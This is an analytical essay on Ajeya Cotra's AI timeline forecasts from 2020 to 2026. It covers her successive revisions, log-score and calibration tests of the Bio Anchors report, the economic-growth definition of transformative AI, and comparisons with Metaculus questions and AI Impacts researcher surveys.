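Cotra lowered her own estimate of the requirement in her two-year update of August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She also gave new probabilities for transformative AI, which she called rough and expected to change.

| By | Probability | Average rise per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | – |
| 2030 | 15% | 1.3 points |
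| 2036 | 35% | 3.3 points |
| 2040 | 50% | 3.8 points |
| 2050 | 60% | 1 point |

Her probability of TAI by 2036 had risen from 15% in 2020 to 35%. She compared the odds to work out what this implied about her evidence. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, and 35% is odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, which is three times as high. Everything she had learned since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For 2050, the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.5.

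Readers thought the curve had an odd shape. The yearly chance of TAI was low between 2026 and 2030, and one reader fixed this by moving the 10% figure to 2027 or 2028. Another pointed out that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, the forecast gave only a 20% chance of it in the following ten years. Cotra replied that a peak made some sense because developers were raising their spending at a rate they couldn't keep up for long. The second reader agreed that spending growth would slow but said nobody could be sure the slowdown would begin right around 2040.

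### Her reasons in 2022

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what would count as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If people needed ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. She thought AI research suited training on short horizons, because programmers leave most of their reasoning in their code, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

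One commenter doubted the tenfold speedup, arguing that researchers' time was not the main limit on progress, because recent records on two well-known benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques and a huge amount of computation. The commenter added that AI developers would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

Her second reason concerned meta-learning, the training of a model to learn new skills efficiently. The need for it had been her main argument for long horizons, but she had decided that the first transformative models could do without it, since a model trained on vast amounts of code could speed up AI research without being a quick learner. She had seen little sign that meta-learning was coming to require less compute.

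She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one subjective second, while the average horizon in her old short-horizon anchor was about 32. The shorter horizon alone cuts the training computation in her formula by a factor of 32.

The other reasons were smaller or harder to quantify:

- Her 2020 trends ignored the feedback from AI progress to research. Profitable AI products would attract more research money, and AI could do some of the research.
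- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Her model already treated this as likely, so it raised her confidence only modestly.
- Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much weight to give this.
- Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. This was a one-off correction to the starting price, and she thought her forecast of the yearly rate had roughly held.

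She also listed considerations against shortening the forecast, including the weak market for language models. She was surprised that nobody had built assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping, or coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning one into a useful product was harder than she had believed.

She also cited DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters. She had assumed that data grew with the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8. One commenter put the best ratio at about 30 data points per parameter. The example worked through earlier had about two, whatever the horizon, so a model of that size would need roughly 15 times as much training. Another reader was baffled that a more efficient way to train models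 could be a reason to expect TAI later. It could be one because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. If developers instead aim for a given level of performance, Chinchilla lets them reach it with a smaller model and less computation. The reader's objection seems right for commercial language models, since developers don't want a brain-sized network for its own sake. Cotra thought the reasons for later dates were much weaker than the reasons for earlier ones.

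Faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons, and entered only through the feedback from investment and automation. A reader asked whether she still expected efficiency to double about every two and a half years, when newer data reportedly suggested a doubling every year. Her 2022 update therefore moved the date in the right direction but left her least accurate input largely unchanged. Her inputs implied growth of about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, and at that rate, bringing a date forward by ten years takes four orders of magnitude. The price correction accounted for one. The rest had to come mostly from a lower compute requirement, and the medium-horizon and short-horizon anchors differ by about three and a half orders of magnitude.

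Cotra wrote that the new dates should in theory shift money towards AI risk from areas such as biosecurity, but that in practice her colleagues already wanted to spend more on AI risk and were short of capacity to find and assess grants. She expected the main effect to be that she would be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people.

### From the 2023 debate to 2025

In *AI Timelines*, a debate from November 2023, Cotra and others discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Cotra's median was 13 years, or about 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, had a median of four years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40 years.

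Kokotajlo thought a developer could train a model almost entirely on short-horizon data and add a little long-horizon practice at the end. He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a moment is one second, each part comes to 10^14 subjective seconds, so by Cotra's formula the long tasks would only double the computation. Cotra largely agreed. In 2020 she had treated short-horizon training plus tinkering as one possibility among several. She now called it the default, and said this change was the biggest adjustment to her timelines.

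She still expected a longer wait than he did, because models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. Both weaknesses seemed fixable to her, but each would require a larger model or more engineering. She added that when judging whether something will take four years or longer, nearly every unforeseen difficulty is a reason to expect it to take longer.

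When Cotra and colleagues discussed their track records, she counted Kokotajlo among a small group whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers, both about how people would build TAI and about how fast the field would move. But she said she had expected more powerful products by 2023, and that the ones available that year were about what she had pictured for 2021.

Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially since the debate. She had helped fund benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI agents to master them in two or three years, but they seemed on course to do so in 12 to 18 months. However, she had expected an agent that could reliably book flights and restaurants to come first, and it had not appeared. She wrote that if she had seen both the faster benchmark progress and such an agent,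 her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

By 2025, Cotra thought there was about a 25% chance that by 2028 AI would help AI research as much as a tenfold increase in labour, and a 50% chance that it would by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% and 10% for those dates, but for transformative AI, a harder milestone. Another forecaster in the discussion thought the two milestones were about two years apart.

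### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 Cotra also answered a survey with forecasts for the end of 2025, which she scored a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from the survey's starting figure, since a friend of hers put the true 2024 revenue at about $6.4 billion.

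In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of that year.

| Quantity | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | Not given |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| People naming technology as the most important issue | 2% | 1–7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

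The index combines scores from many benchmarks. Her forecast extended the index's recent trend, starting from a top score of 154 and adding 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November 4 change to the index's method, so scores published after that date may be on a slightly different scale from the one she had in mind.

She was about 80% confident in each of several predictions. She expected AI to be able to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and organise a child's birthday party, but not to organise a wedding for 100 guests or write, from scratch, a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. The prediction about the paper was too cautious, because AI systems produced mathematics of that standard well before the end of the year.

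Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave 5% for top-expert-dominating AI and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI, a population of systems that could maintain itself and grow without people. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she had called that last milestone plausible within five to ten years.

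In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with links to effective altruism, Cotra said top-expert-dominating AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She defined it as AI that outperforms the best human expert at any task a person could do remotely. She also recalled a panel whose moderator asked who expected AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can, by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but she didn't because she expected it somewhat later.

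On March 5, about seven weeks after making her software forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The best time horizon had been about five hours in January, and METR, where she now worked, estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. That implied more than four doublings in 2026, up from the little over two implied by her January median.

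She also gave a reason horizons might grow even faster. On Planned Obsolescence, she suggested that most projects lasting months are bundles of shorter tasks, which managers can divide among many workers. If so, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubted that this would work completely, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project. Some other forecasters had told her that a 10% chance of full automation of AI research in 2026 was a bit high, but she now thought it was about right after all.

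On November 6, Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreting a new METR investigation as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when AI has made capabilities progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and Anthropic had said it might meet it imminently. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but she did not present this as her median forecast.

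### What the run of revisions shows

| When | Milestone | Cotra's central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a somewhat lower bar | About 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2036 |
| By 2025 | AI worth a tenfold increase in AI research labour | 2031 or 2032 |
| February 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Early 2030s |

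The dates only ever move earlier or stay put, which looks bad. A well-calibrated forecaster cannot expect in advance to move in a particular direction. If Cotra had known in 2020 that she would probably raise her 15% for 2036, she should have raised it immediately. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

P(today) = E[P(later)]

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% probability and sees a one-in-four chance that next year's evidence will raise her estimate to 35%. In the other three cases, her estimate must fall to about 8% on average. A forecaster whose estimate only ever rises may have started with a biased estimate or may be reacting too slowly to new evidence.

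This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. If Cotra had learned nothing after 2020 except that TAI had not yet arrived, her median would have moved a year or so later. Her probability of TAI by 2036 is therefore the cleanest test, and it rose from 15% to 35% in 2022.

A calibrated forecaster can make a move like that fairly often. Suppose many calibrated forecasts all start at 15%. Of those that ever reach 35%, about 35% must come true. If more than 43% of the forecasts reached that level, more than 15% of the whole group would come true, and the starting figure would have been too low. So a rise from 15% to 35% can happen in up to 43% of cases without any bias, and a rise to 75% in up to 20%. If TAI does arrive by 2036, her probability must rise to 100% by then, so the rise adds little to the evidence from the early arrival itself.

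The table also contains fewer separate revisions than it seems to. The 2023 estimate concerns a different milestone from the 2022 one and relies on much the same argument about short horizons. The 2025 milestone is easier than top-expert-dominating AI, so Cotra's view may hardly have changed between 2025 and February 2026. That leaves perhaps two large revisions, in 2022 and around the start of 2025, and two revisions would go in the same direction half the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

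Other forecasters' revisions add little, because they respond to the same measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's time horizons. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, following the METR investigation and four days after Cotra wrote about it. One forecaster who used the group's earlier model had changed their forecast from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July.

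What Cotra wrote in 2022 is better evidence of slow updating. She suspected that she wasn't moving far enough, because a bigger change would make people doubt her past judgement. She also described pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends believed in short timelines and she constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. Later events support her first suspicion, as does the reader's question about algorithmic progress, which pointed to evidence of a faster rate that she could have used at the time.

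Cotra's short-range errors are more mixed. She expected useful products too early and progress on agent tasks too late, then overestimated benchmark results for 2025 and underestimated software ability for 2026. Someone who was simply slow to believe in AI progress would not have expected products too early or overestimated the benchmark results.

Cotra deserves credit for updating in public. She attached dates, probabilities and reasons to her views, named people who had been closer to the truth, and said one of her forecasts was too low ten months before it was due. But each update was a new forecast, made with evidence that nobody had in 2020. A funder that used the 2050 median to choose its grants in 2021 could not change those choices after she moved the median to 2040.

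## Whether a forecast centred on 2050 can be scored yet

Cotra's revisions show that she came to think her 2020 forecast put transformative AI (TAI) too late, but the forecast has to be scored against outcomes. Outcomes can test the report's inputs, the probabilities it gave to early dates, and its median date for TAI. Six years of data have already settled most of the inputs, with spending and prices close to the forecast and algorithmic progress well above it. The early probabilities can be tested over the next ten years, and the median can be tested in 2050, or sooner if TAI arrives before then.

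### The growth defence

In December 2025, Yudkowsky invited readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* to refute his charge that Open Philanthropy had held bad timelines. The commenter titotal replied that nobody knows whether the timelines were bad, because AGI hasn't arrived.

In the same discussion, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett made a more specific defence, pointing out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI and quoting her definition. It takes its standard from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3%, would mean growth of 20–30% a year, enough to double the economy in less than four years. Cotra's report called this a very extreme standard, since most economists consider even 6% growth implausible this century. Barnett thought a median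 of about 2050 was still reasonable for AI that meets this standard, and his own median was around 2045.

AI's achievements in late 2026 make this defence seem like a technicality. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid. Anthropic had reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

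Economic statistics show nothing on that scale. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). For the United States, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the boom has raised GDP. He found that building data centres had raised it by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The estimate is small partly because he assumes that three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. Both figures are total increases since mid-2024, so even the larger one adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, while Cotra's standard requires an extra 20 points or so.

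However, Furman's estimate is only indirect evidence about transformative AI, because it measures demand, meaning spending by companies on data centres and by shareholders who feel richer. Transformative AI would mainly increase supply, by letting the economy produce far more with the same people and equipment. Furman leaves that effect out of his estimate and calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

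Direct studies of productivity also find little effect from AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. These data predate the autumn's advances, but they would have to be wrong by a very large margin for growth to be anywhere near 20%.

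### "If used everywhere profitable"

Barnett is right that growth figures have not refuted the 2050 median, but they could not have done so. Cotra defines TAI by how fast the economy would grow if people used the software wherever it was profitable, whether or not they do. She also writes that the economy would more than double within four years of somebody developing TAI, but that follows only if people do use it wherever it is profitable.

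Suppose a company trains a suitable model in 2032, but regulators keep it out of hospitals and courts, and most firms take fifteen years to reorganise around it. Growth might stay at 4% throughout the 2030s even though TAI, by Cotra's definition, had arrived in 2032. Growth of 3% therefore cannot rule out TAI, although growth of 25% caused by software would show that it exists. AI is clearly not in wide use today, since Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

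The models of 2026 very probably would not qualify even if people used them fully, but showing this takes a thought experiment. Suppose that, fully used, they would triple the speed of a third of all work and do nothing for the rest. Producing the same output would then take 2/3 + 1/9, or 7/9, of the labour, so the economy could produce about 29% more. That is roughly one year of growth at the required rate, after which the growth would stop. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model dropped into the world of the time would double the economy within a couple of years, and that growth would then keep accelerating. To qualify, today's models would have to deliver a similar gain every year, which means continually improving or inventing things that do.

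The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. The meaning of "profitable" is also unclear for a technology in short supply. If every firm tried to use the best models at once, there would not be enough chips to run them, and the price would rise until many uses were no longer profitable. A footnote in the Bio Anchors report loosens the standard further by allowing that AI could be transformative without this pattern of growth.

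### Choosing a different milestone

Many people avoid these difficulties by scoring the report as a forecast of AGI. But forecasts of AGI and of transformative AI can differ by decades. In 2022 Karnofsky referred to a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Barnett objected that the median for his own Metaculus question, about transformative AI, was later than 2100. Karnofsky explained in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that he had meant a separate question about the first AGI system. AGI also has no agreed definition, so the report's critics and defenders can each choose one that suits them.

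Top-expert-dominating AI, the milestone Cotra used in 2026, is easier to check because people can compare AI with the best experts one remote task at a time, without waiting for the economy to change. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI meets this standard in mathematics, but it is little help in judging whether AI could manage a company better than the best executives.

This milestone also exposes a weakness in the growth defence. Cotra assumed in 2020 that a "virtual human" matching people at remote work would be enough for transformative AI, and top-expert-dominating AI would be more capable than that. If it arrives in the early 2030s, as she now expects, and is cheap enough to run, then by her 2020 assumption transformative AI will have arrived too, even if growth statistics don't show it.

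Someone who expects such AI in the early 2030s can keep a median near 2050 only by rejecting Cotra's assumption. There are good reasons to reject it, since factories and power stations take years to build, and an economy with unlimited remote workers might still run short of both. But the Bio Anchors model estimates when somebody could afford to train a model somewhat larger than a brain, and does not account for these shortages. If expert-level AI came in 2031 and rapid growth in 2050, Cotra's date would be right, but for a reason unrelated to her calculation.

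### Scoring the early probabilities

A forecast that gives a probability for every year can earn a score long before its median. Forecasters often use the logarithmic score:

score = log2(p)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and the score falls further below 0 as p gets smaller. If two forecasters gave the outcome probabilities p1 and p2, their scores differ by log2(p1/p2) bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome twice a rival's probability wins by one bit, and one who gave it four times the rival's probability wins by two.

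The rule gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 15% chance can expect an average score of −0.61 by saying 15%. Saying 5% lowers the expected score to −0.71, and saying 50% lowers it to −1.

The table compares the Bio Anchors report with an imaginary forecaster who gave a 50% chance of TAI by the year in question.

| What happens | Report's probability | Rival's probability | Result |
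|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2031 | 9% | 50% | Rival wins by 2.5 bits |
| No TAI by 2031 | 91% | 50% | Report wins by 0.9 bits |
| TAI by 2036 | 15% | 50% | Rival wins by 1.7 bits |
| No TAI by 2036 | 85% | 50% | Report wins by 0.8 bits |

The 9% is the model's probability that the computation would be affordable, and the 15% is Cotra's own rounded figure for arrival. The rival forecasters who give 50% for 2031 and for 2036 have to be different people, because anyone who gave 50% for both years would be ruling out arrival in between. The results for the two years also can't be added together, because TAI that arrives by 2031 has also arrived by 2036.

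Bits measure how far a reader should change their mind. Suppose a reader in 2020 thought Cotra and the rival for 2036 equally likely to have the better model of the world. If TAI arrives by 2036, the reader should favour the rival by 3.3 to 1. If it doesn't, the reader should favour Cotra by 1.7 to 1. The ratios differ because Cotra's probability was much further from 50% than the rival's, so an early arrival would surprise her more than a late one would surprise the rival. An arrival by 2031, to which Cotra gave a 9% probability, would favour the bolder forecaster by 5.6 to 1. That is substantial evidence, but it comes from one event, which could happen even if Cotra had the better model.

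The result depends just as much on which forecaster the report is compared with. Compared with a sceptic who gave TAI a 2% chance by 2036, the report would score 2.9 bits higher if TAI arrived by then and only 0.2 bits lower if it didn't. An early arrival would therefore count heavily against the report in the other comparison and even more heavily in its favour in this one.

The forecast can already be partly scored. The model assigned a 5% chance to the computation needed for TAI being affordable by 2028, so it assigned at least a 95% chance to TAI not having arrived by now. Anyone who in 2020 gave a 30% chance of TAI by the end of 2026 will score about 0.4 bits worse than the model on a logarithmic scale if TAI has not arrived by then.

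### Medians and small probabilities

Cotra's defenders argue that comparing medians makes disagreements about timelines look larger than they are. Forecasters with medians of 2036 and 2050 might give transformative AI a 50% and a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, a difference that one piece of moderately strong evidence could remove. The medians are far apart because the distributions are wide. Cotra's cumulative probability rises by only about two percentage points a year in the 2040s, so adding ten points to every probability would bring the median forward by about five years. It rises more slowly after 2050, so subtracting ten points would delay the median by a decade or more.

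One defender compared the forecast to life expectancy. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but 5% of such women died by 2005. Nobody would have told her that she was going to die in 2020, or called the statistics wrong if she died in 2004.

This is a fair point about how much evidence separates two forecasters, and it's the reason to score probabilities instead of medians. But if the event happens, a 15% forecast still scores worse than a 50% forecast, by the amount in the table.

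Yudkowsky objects for a different reason. He says that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 does not excuse Open Philanthropy, and that such statements were a main way effective altruism did damage. He imagines a ship that has struck an iceberg. Somebody is shouting at the passengers to get into the lifeboats, and a few are beginning to listen, when a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

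The analogy assumes that the ship is sinking, which is what the forecast was supposed to estimate, and that the passengers would otherwise have gone to the lifeboats. Passengers who had not noticed any iceberg might be alarmed to hear an expert put the chance at 10%. Karnofsky replied on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky also posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action and was a bullish bet compared with what most people implicitly believed. Yudkowsky could still be right about the effect on readers, because a well-judged probability can do harm if people hear it as reassurance. But a scoring rule can't settle that complaint, because it is about how the forecast was used.

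In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster does better to say "I don't know" than to say many wrong things. The logarithmic score cannot be applied to that answer, because it contains no probability. If somebody converts it into a probability for a particular year, it can be scored and can score worse than other forecasts.

### Current forecasts in place of the outcome

Most people who have judged the report have not waited for any of these dates. Astral Codex Ten and Karnofsky, for example, both judge an old forecast by a newer one. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043 as the median of Davidson's updated model and says even that "now feels on the late side". Karnofsky, who now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, acknowledged that his earlier timelines might plausibly count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

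Used carefully, this is a sensible thing to do. Current forecasts take account of the progress since 2020, and a good one shows which outcome is more likely. If q is today's probability of TAI by 2036, then the expected lead of the forecaster who said 50% over Cotra's 15% is:

expected lead = 1.7q − 0.8(1 − q)

The expected lead is zero when q is about 31%, so readers should expect the report to lose this comparison only if they now give a higher probability. At 55%, the expected lead is about 0.6 bits, compared with 1.7 bits if the AI actually arrives. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* reasoned similarly about a more demanding milestone, AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's implied forecast would beat Cotra's if such AI came before 2037, put the chance of that at about 55%, and so considered Yudkowsky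 only very mildly ahead.

An expected score can change quickly, however, because current forecasts do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts came to expect AGI later than they had a year before, then moved back towards earlier dates within about six months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing an earlier forecast of a slowdown. In the comparison for 2031, the break-even probability is 26%, so swings of this size could change the expected winner twice in a year without any change to the 2020 report.

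Using these forecasts to test the AI risk community's foresight is also somewhat circular, because many of the forecasters belong to that community. They read the same METR measurements, and some use models descended from Bio Anchors. If they are now too impressed by recent progress, they will wrongly conclude that Cotra was too cautious. The commenter who put Yudkowsky slightly ahead made the related point that Cotra will deserve credit for pushing against the most prominent short timelines if they prove much too short.

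Barnett's defence also depends on a current forecast. He can say that the 2050 median is unrefuted without predicting anything, but his further claim that it is still reasonable rests on his expectation that transformative AI will arrive around 2045.

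## Comparison with Metaculus, expert surveys and superforecasters

By 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus were predicting when general AI would arrive, and AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, had surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI timelines. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several inputs to Cotra's model. Few of these people forecast transformative AI as Cotra defined it, so a fair comparison must account for whether their milestones were easier or harder to reach than hers.

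### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus had two open questions about general AI when Cotra posted her draft. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on August 23, less than four weeks before the draft. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

| Test | General AI | Weakly general AI |
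|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Knowledge or language | Average 90% on a large multi-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject | Score 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to |
| Technical skill | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
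| Control | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play |

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges try to expose the machine. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also requires that at least some humans be able to pass every test. The programming problems come from a benchmark published in 2021, so at least some of the criteria for general AI were set after August 2020. Some of the early movement in the forecast may be due to changes in the question.

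| When | Median for general AI | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Question not yet open | About 2050 |
| Late 2020 | About 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | About 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | – |
| December 2024 | – | December 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – |
| Summer 2025 | July 2032 | May 2027 |
| June 2026 | – | June 2028 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

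People often cite three forecasts from Metaculus' general AI question: about 2032 in late 2020, about 2047 a year later, and about 2033 in early 2026. The 2033 figure is plausible given the readings before and after it, but these three points omit that the forecast had fallen to 2030 by February 2025, according to Metaculus. In July 2026, the middle half of the crowd's distribution on Metaculus ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

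The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was about two years away in both December 2024 and June 2026. Models improved greatly in between, but some of the tests are hard to run. The Loebner competition no longer exists, and a company that trains on most of the internet would struggle to show that its data contained fewer than ten SAT exams.

### Whether the crowd was ahead

In late 2020, the Metaculus crowd's median for general AI was 18 years earlier than Cotra's median for transformative AI. Much of that gap is probably due to the different milestones. A system could pass an exam, build a model car and hold a convincing two-hour conversation without being able to run a research project for six months. It would count as general AI on Metaculus but leave economic growth almost unchanged.

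Metaculus users seem to expect a gap between AGI and transformative AI. The 35 who answered a related question put world economic growth five years after AGI at 7.4% a year, far below the 20–30% that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. The median forecast on Barnett's question about transformative AI, which falls after 2100, also suggests a gap.

The general AI question is harder than Cotra's milestone in two ways. It requires robotic skill, which her "virtual human" does not need, and it includes a Turing test, which a system capable of expert work could fail by knowing too much to pass for a person. But it is probably the easier milestone overall, and if so, the crowd did not consistently expect faster progress than the report did. By October 2021 the crowd's median was 2047, three years before Cotra's date of 2050 for transformative AI. Anyone who expected the easier milestone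 in 2047 would presumably have put transformative AI later than 2050.

Metaculus forecasters did worse on weakly general AI. In early 2020 their median date for a system that could handle school mathematics, ambiguous pronouns and one old video game was about 2050, the date Cotra later gave for AI that would transform the economy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median date moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The 2050 median is hard to reconcile with the median of 2032 given a few months later for general AI, which is harder to achieve. GPT-3's release in between may have changed some minds, but the early medians also came from far fewer people than the 1,900 who have now answered the general AI question.

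In spring 2022, the number of forecasters on that question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, while the median dropped by several years. The newcomers could have caused part of the drop even if no existing forecaster changed their mind. Some people suspected at the time that the newcomers had come from LessWrong and Alexander's blog, where new results from Google and others had caused alarm.

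Metaculus has ties to the AI risk community. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy has funded the site. But anyone can forecast there, and its users do not appear to share the community's fears. The 168 users who answered a question about extinction gave only a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This is weak evidence of their beliefs, however, because forecasters who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive points for it.

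The 2032 median was a good early warning for anyone who saw it in 2020, but it is weak evidence that outsiders knew better than Cotra. The forecasters may have overlapped with her own community, and they were predicting something easier. Within a year, their median had also moved 15 years in the wrong direction, if present forecasts are a guide.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasts with a median near 2050 existed before 2020. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A short version of the paper appeared in 2014, six years before Cotra reached a similar date through a much longer analysis.

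The main series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questions researchers who have published at leading conferences. It uses two milestones, whose definitions appear in *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

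AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. It randomly assigns each respondent one milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Much later |
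| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The respondent counts are for the whole survey, and fewer people answered any one question. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts had 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence. Another group ran a follow-up in 2019, but *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that that group changed the definitions, so much of its data isn't comparable.

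High-level machine intelligence is a stricter milestone than transformative AI in at least one way, because it includes physical work. A forecaster could expect transformative AI in 2050 and high-level machine intelligence in 2060 without contradiction, so these medians alone don't show that Cotra expected faster progress than researchers did.

The timing of the revisions is more informative, and by that measure Cotra responded to the evidence sooner than researchers as a group. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a preliminary date of 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 survey, even though GPT-3 and most of the rise in training budgets that Cotra had tried to extrapolate came between the two surveys. Grace published that figure on August 4, 2022, the same month Cotra moved her median to 2040. The researchers' median then moved 13 years earlier in a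 single year, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous.

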